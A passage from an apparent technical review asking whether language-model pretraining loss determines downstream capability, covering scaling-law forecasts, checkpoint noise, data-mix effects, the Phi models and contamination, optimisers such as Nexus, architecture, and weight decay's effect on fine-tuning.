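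This is evidence that loss does not fully summarize ability, since the recipe was fixed and the pretraining loss did not show two groups. However, the models that scored near zero on the four-option test were well below chance because they failed to give a valid option at all, so much of the difference was in learning the answer format rather than the subject. The larger model did not split at the 10% mixture, which suggests that luck matters mainly near a threshold. Fine-tuning on a task can also move such thresholds, making the ability appear in smaller models.

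### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

The good forecasts by Gadre and colleagues were for an average over 17 tasks selected from the 46 they tested. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that formed a straight line against a suitably transformed loss.

Scores on the other 28 tasks did not follow the loss. Some fell as the loss improved, and others changed direction. Some improved but with a lot of noise, some showed no trend, and some stayed flat before rising steeply.

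The 39% figure applies only to these models and tests. The models were small by current standards, and a task too hard for all of them will show no trend, even if one would appear at lower losses. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the original study but not in DataDecide, a separate collection of public models with up to 1 billion parameters. The DataDecide models covered a narrower range of losses.

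Details of the test also affect whether scores follow the loss. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down as loss decreased in the original study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two projects used different model architectures, prompts and question formats, and the original study also offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues left out another benchmark, SIQA, because a version of the testing software had contained wrong answer labels.

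The choice of validation text can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they plotted benchmark scores against loss on C4 text, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, and the RedPajama models were ahead on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code, the C4 models were ahead on both tests. This is probably because RedPajama includes code, so its models have learned less about ordinary prose than C4 models with the same loss on code.

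### Scores that change between checkpoints

Benchmark scores fluctuate even within a single training run. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, studied seven models from the Japanese LLM-jp project, which have 150 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They tested checkpoints saved every few hundred to roughly a thousand steps. Scores improved over the long run but kept rising and falling in all nine task categories except machine translation. The models' answers to many questions alternated between right and wrong until late in training.

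Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.9 percentage points for multiple-choice questions, 1.2 for question answering, 0.5 for mathematical reasoning and 0.6 for the average of all categories. If two checkpoints' scores fluctuate independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 4 points on multiple-choice questions. A 3-point gap between two models in that category could therefore easily come from the choice of checkpoint.

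Scores did not reliably fluctuate less between checkpoints in larger models. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the fluctuations and slightly raised the mean score in most categories. Every checkpoint was tested on the same questions, so the fluctuations came from the models rather than from the choice of questions. These fluctuations limit how well any smooth function of loss can predict a single score.

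### Forecasts that use more than average loss

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting task loss instead of accuracy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this reduced the error of scaling-law predictions on 73.3% of benchmarks. On 90.0% of benchmarks, it also made it easier to predict from small models which of two larger models would do better. But forecasters who need an accuracy figure must still convert the predicted loss into one.

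Converting predicted loss into accuracy can introduce large errors. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared forecasting accuracy directly from compute with forecasting loss first and then converting it to accuracy. The two-step method often fitted the existing models better but predicted larger ones worse, because the second step amplified errors from the first. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a two-step forecast when all the available models were still near zero accuracy. The forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. Models that had already begun to succeed would have determined the shape of the curve from loss to accuracy, but small errors in predicted bits per byte still led to poor forecasts.

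*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network on scores and token probabilities from 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 text collections. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts accuracy over the rest. Across 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves (S-shaped functions of average loss) fitted separately to each task. It also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

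The logistic curves received the true future loss instead of having to predict it. Even with this advantage, their errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families, including one with a different architecture, as on runs that differed only in random seed. The neural network's improvement over the curves varied by task. Its error on HellaSwag was 0.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the curves, but on BoolQ it was 5.3, compared with 6.5.

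Another remedy is to measure predictions on text that resembles the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ran worked solutions, written by strong reasoning models, through 18 weaker or smaller models. It recorded ten statistics at each token, including how uncertain the model's prediction was and whether the solution's token was among the model's five most likely choices. Averaging each statistic in eight ways gave 80 "proxy metrics". The researchers trained a formula to combine these metrics on four hard benchmarks and used it to rank the models on two others. The rank correlation with actual performance averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

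The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of pretraining loss, because all 18 models had gone through post-training and their loss was no longer that of their base models. A second experiment avoids this by following the pretraining of one model, OLMo-3-7B. Curves fitted to its first 80,000 steps were used to predict accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. The typical error (root mean square, averaged over benchmarks) was 2.4 percentage points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

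No proxy was best on every benchmark. Loss was far more accurate on ARC Easy, with an error of 0.1 points against 4.9. On HellaSwag, the curve based on loss fitted the early checkpoints well but missed the final score by 9.4 points. A good fit to past checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that a relationship will last, even within one run. These results also come from a single model, so they do not establish how well the proxies would forecast the scores of others.

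### Predictable scores and stable relationships

The success of a flexible predictor shows that training runs have regularities it can learn. This does not establish that capability is a stable function of loss, which would require models with the same loss to have the same capability, because the predictor can make accurate forecasts from other information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a version of the network that received only earlier accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement over logistic curves. Token-level probabilities supplied the remaining 10%, and adding average loss gave no benefit.

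Early accuracies probably help because they show how a new run compares with older ones, including any constant offset between model families. The network also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data, so it had learned something fairly general about how accuracy develops. But this is little help to a regulator who has a loss figure and no test scores.

Downstream performance can also be hard to forecast even when its relationship to loss is stable. If a capability improves only after loss falls below a threshold, the rise can't be predicted from the scores of early models, yet any two models with equal loss can still get equal scores. In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues accept this distinction. They expect their perplexity-capability correspondence to hold even for capabilities that nobody could have predicted, but they assume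 this based on earlier work and do not test it again.

On this view, the 39% figure measures how many tasks are easy to extrapolate and gives little evidence of how many depend on loss alone. Testing whether a task depends on loss alone requires several models that reach the same loss in different ways. Zhao and colleagues come close to such a test in their experiments with random seeds. They found differences in ability that did not show up in pretraining loss, though only in small models and mostly near the point where an ability first appears.

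## Does the training data change what a given loss is worth?

Changing the random seed can produce models with the same loss but different abilities, and changing the training data can produce larger differences. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the data, tokenizer, architecture, size and optimisation settings of their models one at a time. Changing the data shifted the curve relating pretraining loss to task loss at least ten times as far as any other change.

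### How two models can share an average

An average loss can hide a difference in skill. Suppose the held-out text is 90% ordinary prose and 10% mathematics. The loss in bits per byte is then

L = 0.9 · L_prose + 0.1 · L_maths

The table gives invented losses for three models. A and B are the same size but have different training mixes. C is a larger model with the same mix as A.

| Model | Prose loss | Maths loss | Average if 90% of the text is prose | Average if 50% is prose |
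|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B (more maths in training) | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| C (larger version of A) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On the first held-out text, A and B have the same loss, but B predicts maths far better and will probably solve more maths problems. B's loss is 0.03 higher than A's on prose and 0.27 lower on maths, and these differences cancel because maths makes up only a tenth of the text. C has a lower average loss than B but is still worse at maths. If half the held-out text were maths, B would have the lowest loss of the three.

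This ambiguity mostly disappears when the training mix is fixed. As a developer scales A up to C, the prose and maths losses fall together, so each average loss corresponds to one maths loss. Changing the mix changes the combination of prose and maths losses behind each average.

*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports the same problem in real models. Changing only the proportions of the subsets within one training corpus changed downstream scores. Open models with the same validation loss also differed on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The paper attributes these differences to averaging the loss equally over all tokens, and proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a capability.

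### The shifted power law

The equation that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used comes from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They started from a compute-to-loss law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + s^β, where s = (A/N)^(α/β) + B/D

E is the lowest loss that unlimited parameters and training text could reach, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Now take two texts, x and y, and assume that model size and training length trade off in the same way for both. The losses then depend on the same quantity s, with L_x − E_x = s^β and L_y − E_y = K · s^(κβ). Eliminating s gives the shifted power law:

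L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

In the loss-to-task link, x is general held-out text and y is a benchmark's correct answers. E_x and E_y are again the lowest losses that training on the given corpus could reach. K sets the scale of the curve, and the exponent κ sets its curvature. The curve is a straight line if κ is 1. If κ is above 1, each further improvement on x brings a smaller improvement on y than the last, and if κ is below 1, it brings a larger one.

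The law has no term for the training corpus, but all four constants can depend on it. If E_x is 2.0, E_y is 3.0, K is 1.2 and κ is 0.8, a model with a pretraining loss of 3.0 nats has a task loss of 4.2, and one with a pretraining loss of 2.5 has a task loss of 3.69. If a second corpus raises E_y to 3.5 and the other constants stay the same, a model trained on it to a pretraining loss of 2.5 has a task loss of 4.19. That is almost the same as the first model's task loss, even though its pretraining loss is half a nat lower. A change in E_y alone shifts the curve by a constant, but a change in K or κ alters its slope, so the gap in task loss between two corpora can then grow or shrink as pretraining loss falls.

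Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the law with 528 models, 88 trained on each of six corpora that ranged from web pages to mathematics to pure code. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The fitted curves also predicted the losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the largest models in the fit.

For most pairs of general texts, κ was close to 1. Exceptions included models trained on web text and tested on code, where κ was above 1, so further drops in loss on web text reduced loss on code by less and less. The fitted curves implied that even with unlimited size and data, these models would have a much higher loss on code than a model could reach by training on code directly. For benchmark answers, κ was usually below 1, perhaps because benchmarks need rarer material, which models learn only late in training or at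 larger sizes.

The rate at which loss falls is a poor guide to what a given loss means for downstream performance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) trained the same architecture on FineWeb, a large web collection, and on FineWeb-Edu, a subset filtered for educational content. The loss curves had nearly the same exponents, 0.117 and 0.115, but the FineWeb-Edu models did better on downstream tasks at equal compute.

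A developer can estimate much of the effect of a new corpus by training a few small models on it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used existing models from one corpus and eight small models from a new one to predict the HellaSwag task loss of a large model trained on the new corpus. Their best prediction was off by 1.2% on average, compared with 9.2% when they assumed the corpus made no difference. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, their best prediction was off by 10.2%.

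### Changing one factor at a time

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a single architecture and training procedure, so their results could not show how much the data mattered compared with other choices. To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama and Mamba models, two quite different architectures, with up to about 420 million parameters, and added public GPT, Llama and Mamba models with up to 20 billion. They trained their own models on FineWeb-Edu, the general web collection C4, and a version of The Pile (a mix of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources) without copyrighted material.

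Mayilvahanan and colleagues used curves that relate a model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers of nine benchmarks. To test whether a factor changed this relationship, they compared models that differed in that factor but matched in the others. If both sets of models fell on the same curve, the factor had not changed the relationship, even if it had made training more efficient.

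The size of each shift is the area between two fitted curves, for losses between 0 and 2 bits per byte. Changing the training data gave an area of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the tokenizer and 0.02 each for architecture, optimiser settings, model size and context length. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved the curve slightly.

Three of their Llama models show how this happens. All have 417 million parameters and had processed about 8 billion tokens. The losses below are in nats per token.

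| Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on The Pile | Average loss on five general texts | MMLU task loss | HellaSwag task loss | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same average loss on general text, like A and B in the invented example, but their average task losses differ by 0.74 nats. The FineWeb-Edu model is much better at predicting educational pages, and the C4 model offsets this in the general average by doing better on C4 text, with a loss of 3.17 against about 3.65. The Pile model has the lowest general loss of the three, but its task loss is well above the FineWeb-Edu model's.

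MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models. Without it, the gap shrinks to about 0.16 nats, and on HellaSwag the C4 model is slightly ahead. So at a given loss, the FineWeb-Edu model does not do better on every task. Part of its advantage on MMLU may come from familiarity with the format of exam questions, since educational pages contain many of them.

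This is strong evidence that data can change the relationship between loss and task performance, because the comparisons isolate the data and the shifts are large. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in current systems. The largest public models in the study were all trained on versions of The Pile, so the comparisons between substantially different corpora involve models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Task loss also doesn't always predict accuracy. One Mamba model's task loss on ARC Challenge followed the fitted curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The study also didn't include post-training, which might narrow a gap caused by unfamiliar question formats.

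### How far the mix moves benchmark scores

In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. The training data differed only in the proportions of text drawn from the same 17 parts of The Pile. Average scores on 13 benchmarks ranged from 43.7% to 47.9%. Scores ranged from 18.9% to 33.5% on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but only from 32.4% to 33.9% on Social IQA, a test of everyday social reasoning.

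Chance cannot explain most of the 4.2-point range in the averages. When the same team repeated a few runs and scored them on a similar set of tests, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Noise of that size would spread 64 identical models over about 1.4 points.

The lowest-scoring mix was one-third biomedical papers and one-quarter arXiv papers, with less than 1% general web pages. A mix with 62% web pages was among the best. These models had equal compute rather than equal loss, so the range of scores does not by itself show that models with the same loss score higher with some mixes than others. It does show how inaccurate a forecast based on compute alone can be.

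Liu and colleagues then compared the scores with each model's loss on different kinds of text. Loss on general web pages tracked most tasks best, and its correlation with HellaSwag scores was close to perfect. They had expected loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide, because many benchmarks draw on it. They suggest that loss on web pages works well because the pages cover so many subjects. Much of the effect of the mix on HellaSwag therefore showed up in loss, provided that loss was measured on suitable text.

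They used this finding to choose a mix. They trained 512 tiny models, fitted a formula to predict the loss on web pages from the mix's proportions, and searched for the proportions with the lowest predicted loss. The resulting mix was 87% web pages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for The Pile's original proportions.

Loss on held-out text from a developer's own corpus can be a much worse guide to benchmark scores than loss on other text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a team that chose a batch size by minimising loss on held-out training documents. By that measure, halving the batch in a run of 2 trillion tokens should not have helped, but it raised the mean benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%. When the team ranked models by this loss, the ranking agreed with the benchmark ranking only 42% of the time. Agreement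 rose to 87% when the team used loss on selected web pages instead, 93% with benchmark data and 94% with selected code. The last figure is inflated because the team had picked the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks.

### Can a formula account for the mix?

If the effect of a mix is regular, a developer can predict it, and a given loss is still informative once the mix is known. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, propose a formula for the loss on any chosen validation text:

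L(r, M) = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (ηᵢ(r)^αᵢ · M^βᵢ)

Here r lists each data set's share of the mix, and M is the model's size. The sum runs over a few hidden domains, such as factual recall or reasoning, which the data sets contain in different amounts. ηᵢ(r) is the share of domain i in the whole mix, and C, Kᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ are constants. A domain's term is large when the mix contains little of that domain or when the model is small.

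The formula is based on the idea that a model has limited capacity, which training divides between domains to minimise total loss. This division changes as models grow. In one experiment with a fixed mix, going from a small to a large model reduced the loss on maths text 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much. The best mix therefore depends on model size. According to the fitted formula, larger models should get more knowledge data and less maths and code. Comparing two corpora with small models can therefore give the wrong answer for large ones.

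Li and colleagues also replaced the single average loss with losses on many texts. They predicted accuracy on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of these losses, fitting the weights separately for each benchmark. In the two-domain example, the maths loss would get most of the weight for a maths benchmark, and the function would correctly predict higher accuracy for B.

The errors were low on all 14 benchmarks. However, an accurate fit took more than 200 validation sets, and Li and colleagues had only 80 checkpoints to fit the weights and 20 to test them. All the checkpoints came from one series of models, so the test does not show whether the same weights would work for another developer's models.

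They tested the whole procedure on a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. With the recommended mix, the model's weighted average over seven benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 49.6% for the best human-designed mix and 52.6% for the best competing formula. The HumanEval score rose from 35.4% to 45.1%, while MMLU hardly changed. The mixes differed only in a final stage of 20 billion tokens, so even a late and fairly short change of data can change one ability a lot.

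In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effects of data carry over from small models to larger ones. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. In about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes predicted the better corpus more accurately than this single-size comparison for the same compute.

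The 80% figure suggests that much of a corpus's advantage persists as models grow. But Magnusson, Tai and colleagues often saw the curves for different corpora cross, which would not happen if the gaps between them were constant. Some of these crossings are probably noise, because the standard deviation of scores between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points.

### The Phi models and contamination

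Microsoft's Phi models were an early case of a developer relying on carefully chosen and synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion tokens of web text selected for "textbook quality" and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. A comparison in *Dr. Boot* (2025) gives 29.3% for CodeGen-Mono, which had 12 times as many parameters and about 80 times as much training data.

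*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the approach to common sense and general knowledge. The team trained phi-1.5 on phi-1's data and roughly 20 billion new tokens of artificial textbook-like text. To measure what the artificial text contributed, they also trained one version only on web data and another on both kinds of text.

The main objection to such results is contamination. If generated exercises closely resemble the test questions, a high score may reflect practice on those questions rather than general programming ability. This could happen even if nobody copied the test, because the model that writes the exercises may have been trained on it. The usual reply is that developers can remove training examples that overlap with the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats rigorous decontamination as a necessary part of generating training data for this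 reason.

Decontamination addresses the concern that the model copied test answers, but training on exercises in the same style as the test can still raise its score more than its ability on other programs. Phi-1 is also weak evidence about pretraining loss, because Gunasekar and colleagues fine-tuned it on coding exercises after pretraining and did not compare it with CodeGen-Mono at equal loss. The comparison shows that well-chosen data can make training more efficient, so that a much smaller model trained on much less text can do well on a narrow test.

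### Why some studies still find a single curve

These results seem to conflict with those of Qin and colleagues, whose models all fell on one curve whether they trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. Lourie and colleagues found that perplexity corresponded to capability even across randomised architectures, but this correspondence requires a fixed mix of pretraining data, which may explain the apparent conflict. In their words, "The data defines a curve of capabilities; the loss decides a point" on it.

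The studies differ in how far apart their training sources were and in the text they used to measure loss:

| Study | Difference in training data | Text used to measure loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Repeats and paraphrases of one corpus | The same corpus | One curve |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | The Pile with and without duplicates | FineWeb-Edu | Slightly different curves |
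| Lourie and colleagues | C4 and RedPajama | C4 | One curve on HellaSwag, different curves on CoQA |
| Lourie and colleagues | C4 and RedPajama | Computer code | Different curves on both tests |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile | FineWeb-Edu | Clearly different curves |

Paraphrasing a document changes its style but keeps its subject, so the models in the first row had learned about much the same subjects. Filtering web pages for educational content changes the subjects, which is probably why FineWeb-Edu and C4 give such different results on MMLU even though both come from the web. Adding text that resembles a benchmark would move the curve for that benchmark even further.

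Huang and colleagues found that a single line fit 31 public models, which is harder to explain because the models came from many organisations with different data. It probably helped that large developers all draw heavily on web pages, so their corpora may differ less than FineWeb-Edu and The Pile do. It probably also helped that the study compared loss and scores separately for each subject area, which avoids much of the averaging problem. Data could still have an effect, because the fit's errors of two to four points are not much smaller than the full 4.2-point range that Liu and colleagues produced by changing the mix.

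## Can architecture or optimisation change capability at the same loss?

Models trained on the same text can differ in architecture or in optimisation, the procedure that uses each batch of text to update the weights. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that neither factor has much effect on the curve relating pretraining loss to task loss. Other researchers, however, have built models with equal or nearly equal loss but different abilities. Most of these differences are small compared with the effect of changing the data, and some appear only after fine-tuning, which is further training of a base model on examples of a task.

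### The settings behind the shared curve

Llama is a transformer, whose predictions draw directly on every earlier token, while Mamba condenses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained both architectures at two sizes on each of their three corpora. The average task losses of the two architectures differed by 0.02 to 0.18 nats, whereas those of the FineWeb-Edu and C4 versions of one Llama model differed by 0.74 nats.

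The two largest gaps came from FineWeb-Edu. Mamba had the lower task loss at both sizes, even though the two architectures had the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The averages also understate how much the gap matters. Without MMLU, architecture made a difference of 0.17 nats for the larger FineWeb-Edu models, about the same as the 0.16 nats between FineWeb-Edu and C4. But architecture hardly mattered at that size on C4 and The Pile.

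The optimisation tests covered a narrow range, with two learning rates, two schedules for lowering them, and weight decay of 0.1 or 0.033. These are common values, so the results are good evidence about ordinary practice but weak evidence about unusual recipes. Some public models that use the same weights for their input and output layers did depart from the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite Saunshi and colleagues, who found that adding layers gradually during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

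### Flat minima and implicit bias

A large network can make the same predictions, and so have the same loss, with many different settings of its weights. A training procedure may still tend to reach some of these settings rather than others. Researchers call this implicit bias.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether language models with the same pretraining loss could differ in downstream performance. To make sure that losses were equal, they used artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The text came from a random grammar, a random process with hidden states, and an OPT model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. For the grammar text, for example, the minimum was 3.196 nats. They trained models until the loss was close to the minimum, then tested how well the models could classify text, either after fine-tuning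 or with a simple classifier attached to the frozen model.

Models with almost the same pretraining loss differed in downstream accuracy in three situations. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Ordinary training also did better than training with an extra objective designed to worsen downstream performance without raising the pretraining loss.

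Liu and colleagues explain these differences by the flatness of the minimum, which is how slowly the loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. For a small change δ in one weight,

L ≈ L_min + ½ · h · δ²

where h is the curvature. If h is 1, a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 nats. If h is 100, the same change raises it by 0.5. Adding up the curvatures over all the weights gives a measure of sharpness called the trace of the Hessian.

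Training on small random batches adds noise to every update. Liu and colleagues proved that, among solutions with the lowest possible loss, this noise moves the weights towards flatter ones. In their experiments, flatter models did better on downstream tasks. Their proof that flatness produces more useful features covers only a simplified language of nested brackets.

The models were trained on the same text and reached nearly the same loss, so the study is convincing evidence that loss does not determine every ability. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice, because the models filled in masked words rather than predicting the next token, and the differences were clearest near the minimum loss, which Liu and colleagues considered to require too much compute to reach on real text.

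### Nexus: an optimiser that favours shared minima

In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make ordinary language models differ in capability at the same loss. Pretraining minimises the average loss over many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. The final weights may be a compromise far from the best weights for each source, or they may be close to the best weights for all of them. Chen and colleagues argue that weights close to the best for every source work better on new tasks, even if the average loss is the same.

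They prove this for a simplified case in which every source has a bowl-shaped loss with the same curvature a. If the K sources and the new task come from the same distribution, then

expected loss on the new task = expected training loss + a · σ²/K

where σ² measures how far apart the best weights for different tasks are. With a = 1 and K = 10, reducing σ² from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the expected loss on the new task by 0.03, at the same training loss.

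Finding the best weights for each source during training would take far too much compute. Nexus instead encourages gradients, the directions that reduce the loss fastest, to agree between sources. An ordinary optimiser adds up gradients from several small batches, all calculated at the same weights. Nexus works as follows:

1. It makes a copy of the model.
2. It updates the copy after each small batch, so that each gradient is calculated where the previous step ended.
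3. It passes the copy's total movement to a standard optimiser, AdamW, in place of the summed gradient.
4. AdamW updates the original model, and the cycle starts again.

The copy's total movement includes a small extra term that favours weights at which gradients from different batches point in similar directions. Consecutive batches usually come from different sources, so the term also makes gradients from different sources more similar. The method adds almost no computation.

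Chen and colleagues compared Nexus with plain AdamW on models with 3 billion parameters. Task loss and accuracy below are averages over eight benchmarks. Each cell gives AdamW first and Nexus second.

| Setting | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task loss (nats) | Accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1.606 / 1.602 | 1.633 / 1.601 | 37.1% / 40.3% | 44% / 59% |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1.591 / 1.588 | 1.623 / 1.593 | 38.0% / 41.7% | 54% / 62% |
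| Different learning-rate schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 1.572 / 1.541 | 41.0% / 43.4% | 60% / 59% |

The most striking result, a 15-point gain on GSM8K, disappeared under the other learning-rate schedule. Other individual scores were also erratic. For example, the AdamW model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 32.8% to 23.4% when the model trained for twice as long. Average task loss improved much more consistently, by about 0.03 nats in all three comparisons, so the effect is probably real.

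Changing the schedule for AdamW alone lowered pretraining loss by 0.080 nats and task loss by 0.061. At that rate, a 0.032-nat improvement in task loss would normally require pretraining loss to fall by about 0.04 nats, ten times the difference between AdamW and Nexus in the main comparison. The gain in accuracy grew with model size, from 0.8 percentage points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest.

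Nexus may work partly by changing what the model learns from its data, as a different data mix would. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the training text from 10% to 70%, Nexus's advantage on mathematics shrank, while its advantage on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. They suggest that Nexus helps most with subjects that are scarce in the training text.

Their results for Muon, another recent optimiser, agree with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Muon lowered pretraining loss by 0.029 nats and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, but its curve of task loss against pretraining loss almost coincided with AdamW's. Switching to a better optimiser therefore does not normally change downstream performance at a given pretraining loss. Nexus is different because its objective includes something besides the loss.

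### Depth, width and experts

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the average benchmark scores were almost identical, at 52.2% for the wide model and 52.3% for the deep one. The deep model scored higher on GSM8K (38.1% to 35.3%) and MMLU (52.9% to 51.5%), while the wide model scored higher on tests of everyday language and common sense such as HellaSwag (65.9% to 64.9%).

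This pattern would make sense if extra layers helped with problems that take several steps. However, the deep model also had twice the wide model's peak learning rate. When Chen and Wei trained the same deep design at the wide model's rate in a separate experiment, its average fell to 49.4% and its GSM8K score to 31.1%, both below the wide model's. The best learning rate may well differ between the two shapes, so using the same rate for both isn't necessarily a fair comparison either. Still, changing the learning rate moved the deep model's scores by more than the original gap between the two models.

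Some older evidence suggests that depth helps. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Tay and colleagues in which a deep, narrow transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss.

A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) increased the number of experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. Memorisation kept improving, but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that a model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some problems about graphs (networks of connected points), however many experts it has, although a slightly wider ordinary model can.

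A model can get better at predicting text by storing more facts or by reasoning better. If extra experts lower the loss mainly by storing facts, a mixture-of-experts model will reason less well than an ordinary model with the same loss. The gap would be largest on benchmarks that require little knowledge, and averaging over many tests could hide it.

### Base models that respond differently to fine-tuning

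In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay to study how it affects a base model's ability to learn from further training. At a learning rate of 0.0004, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.004% of each weight per step, and a weight decay of 1.0 removes 0.04%. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, six of which required written reasoning.

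The weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss was usually too low for the best reasoning after fine-tuning:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay for fine-tuned reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
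| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is the most informative because Han and colleagues tested those models before and after fine-tuning. With weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the pretraining losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats. The base models scored 61%, 60% and 56% on five tests of common sense and science, so the models with lower loss scored higher. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, both models with higher weight decay did better than the 0.1 model, which had the lowest loss.

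Han and colleagues tested 216 fine-tuned models and found that the advantage of higher weight decay held when they changed the fine-tuning settings. Higher weight decay also made it easier for a simple classifier to identify topic and sentiment from a model's internal representations, and it reduced overfitting to the training text, but the experiments do not establish that either effect caused the improvement. Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning.

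Pretraining for too long may also make a model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Pretraining on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion improved the base model, but after instruction tuning the longer-trained model did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks. They attribute this to sensitivity that grows with pretraining, so that a given change to the weights does more damage to what the model has already learned.

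Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their models kept improving on downstream tasks as training continued. But these models had almost reached the lowest possible loss on artificial text and only had to classify sentences, so both results can be right. Flatness could explain both if training makes the weights less sensitive in one setting and more sensitive in the other, but this is still a guess.

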